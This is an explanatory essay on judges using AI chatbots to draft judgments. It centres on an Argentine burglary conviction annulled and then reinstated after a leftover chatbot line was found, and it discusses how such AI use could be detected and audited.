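The clearest criminal case comes from Argentina, where a judge in Esquel, Chubut, sentenced a man in June 2025 to two and a half years in prison for burgling a flat. The evidence included footage from neighbourhood cameras and an expert's comparison of the man and his car with the images. The defence argued that both were invalid, because the police had not properly documented how they obtained the footage and the expert's report bore a later date than the one the defence had been given. The judge rejected these objections in section IV of his judgment.

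The defence appealed, mainly on the evidence, and neither side mentioned AI. While checking section IV, the appeal judges noticed a line just above it that the trial judge had copied from the chatbot along with its text. In English, the line reads "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial before another judge. The court relied on Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), a directive that had been in place for two months when the trial judge signed. It requires human review of AI text and protection of personal data. The appeal judges found several faults:

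- Nobody could tell which chatbot the judge had used or what he had asked it to do, so they could not trace his reasoning.
- The text contained the names of people in the case, which suggested that he had given them to the chatbot.
- He could not have reviewed the text properly, or he would have deleted the remark.

They thought he had probably delegated the decision itself, and admitted that without the leftover sentence they would never have discovered it.

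The prosecutors appealed, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a judge's deliberation is secret and that he does not have to list the materials he used. An appeal court reviews the reasons he published, not how he produced them. The directive binds judges, but breaking it voids a judgment only if the breach seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or caused the defendant concrete harm. The case went back to a new panel to decide the defence's original complaints.

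The ruling has a reasonable argument behind it, but clerks have long drafted judgments that judges sign, and no court annuls those for lack of a record of who wrote what. Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) takes this objection seriously in *Copiar y pegar*. Unlike a chatbot, a clerk works from the file, answers to the court and can face discipline. But a judge can sign a clerk's draft unread, or check a chatbot's draft line by line. Giammalva Bonfigli concludes that authorship matters less than whether anyone can verify that the judge critically reviewed the text.

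The highest court's test makes that verification very difficult because a defendant must show concrete harm, and the instructions and draft that might reveal it are in the judge's chatbot account. German drivers and Post Office managers faced a similar problem. Germany's Constitutional Court eased it for drivers by giving them access to the data first, whereas Chubut's court treated the equivalent records as part of the judge's private deliberation.

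The case also weakens the prediction that written reasons let a later reader see when a tool played a part. The prediction held for the Spanish prison rulings because judges named the score. But a chatbot can write the reasons, including a coherent paragraph rejecting defence objections that the judge has barely considered. An appeal court that looks only for gaps and contradictions may find none.

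### Mistakes that leave a trace

The known cases elsewhere also came to light through visible errors. In 2025 two American federal district judges issued civil orders full of errors, which *Robot Judges?*, a student law review article, traces to clerks who left research to chatbots without checking it. Lawyers in both cases noticed the errors. One of the judges, Julien Neals, withdrew his opinion in a securities case. Party-run procedure worked here because the losing side has every reason to look up the cases cited against it.

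A one-sided summary of a witness's evidence is harder to detect than an invented precedent, which anyone can search for, and the defence is unlikely to suspect that a chatbot wrote the summary. In one Colombian criminal case, a court used ChatGPT to assess how the amount of alcohol the victim had drunk affected events. Courts normally put such questions to an expert, whom both sides can challenge.

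The practice could therefore be common even though few cases are known. For example, if one AI-drafted judgment in 200 contained a slip like the one in Esquel, and appeal judges read one judgment in five, they would see one such slip for every 1,000 AI-drafted judgments.

Better evidence would have to come from records that do not rely on judges' honesty about their own AI use. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that UNESCO's guidelines of December 2025 stress auditability, but they are not binding on courts. Brazil's automatic log comes closest to a usable source. An auditor could draw a random sample of logged criminal judgments, compare each AI draft with the version the judge signed, and have lawyers check both against the case file. That would show how often judges corrected a wrong draft, but it would miss any AI use on their phones.
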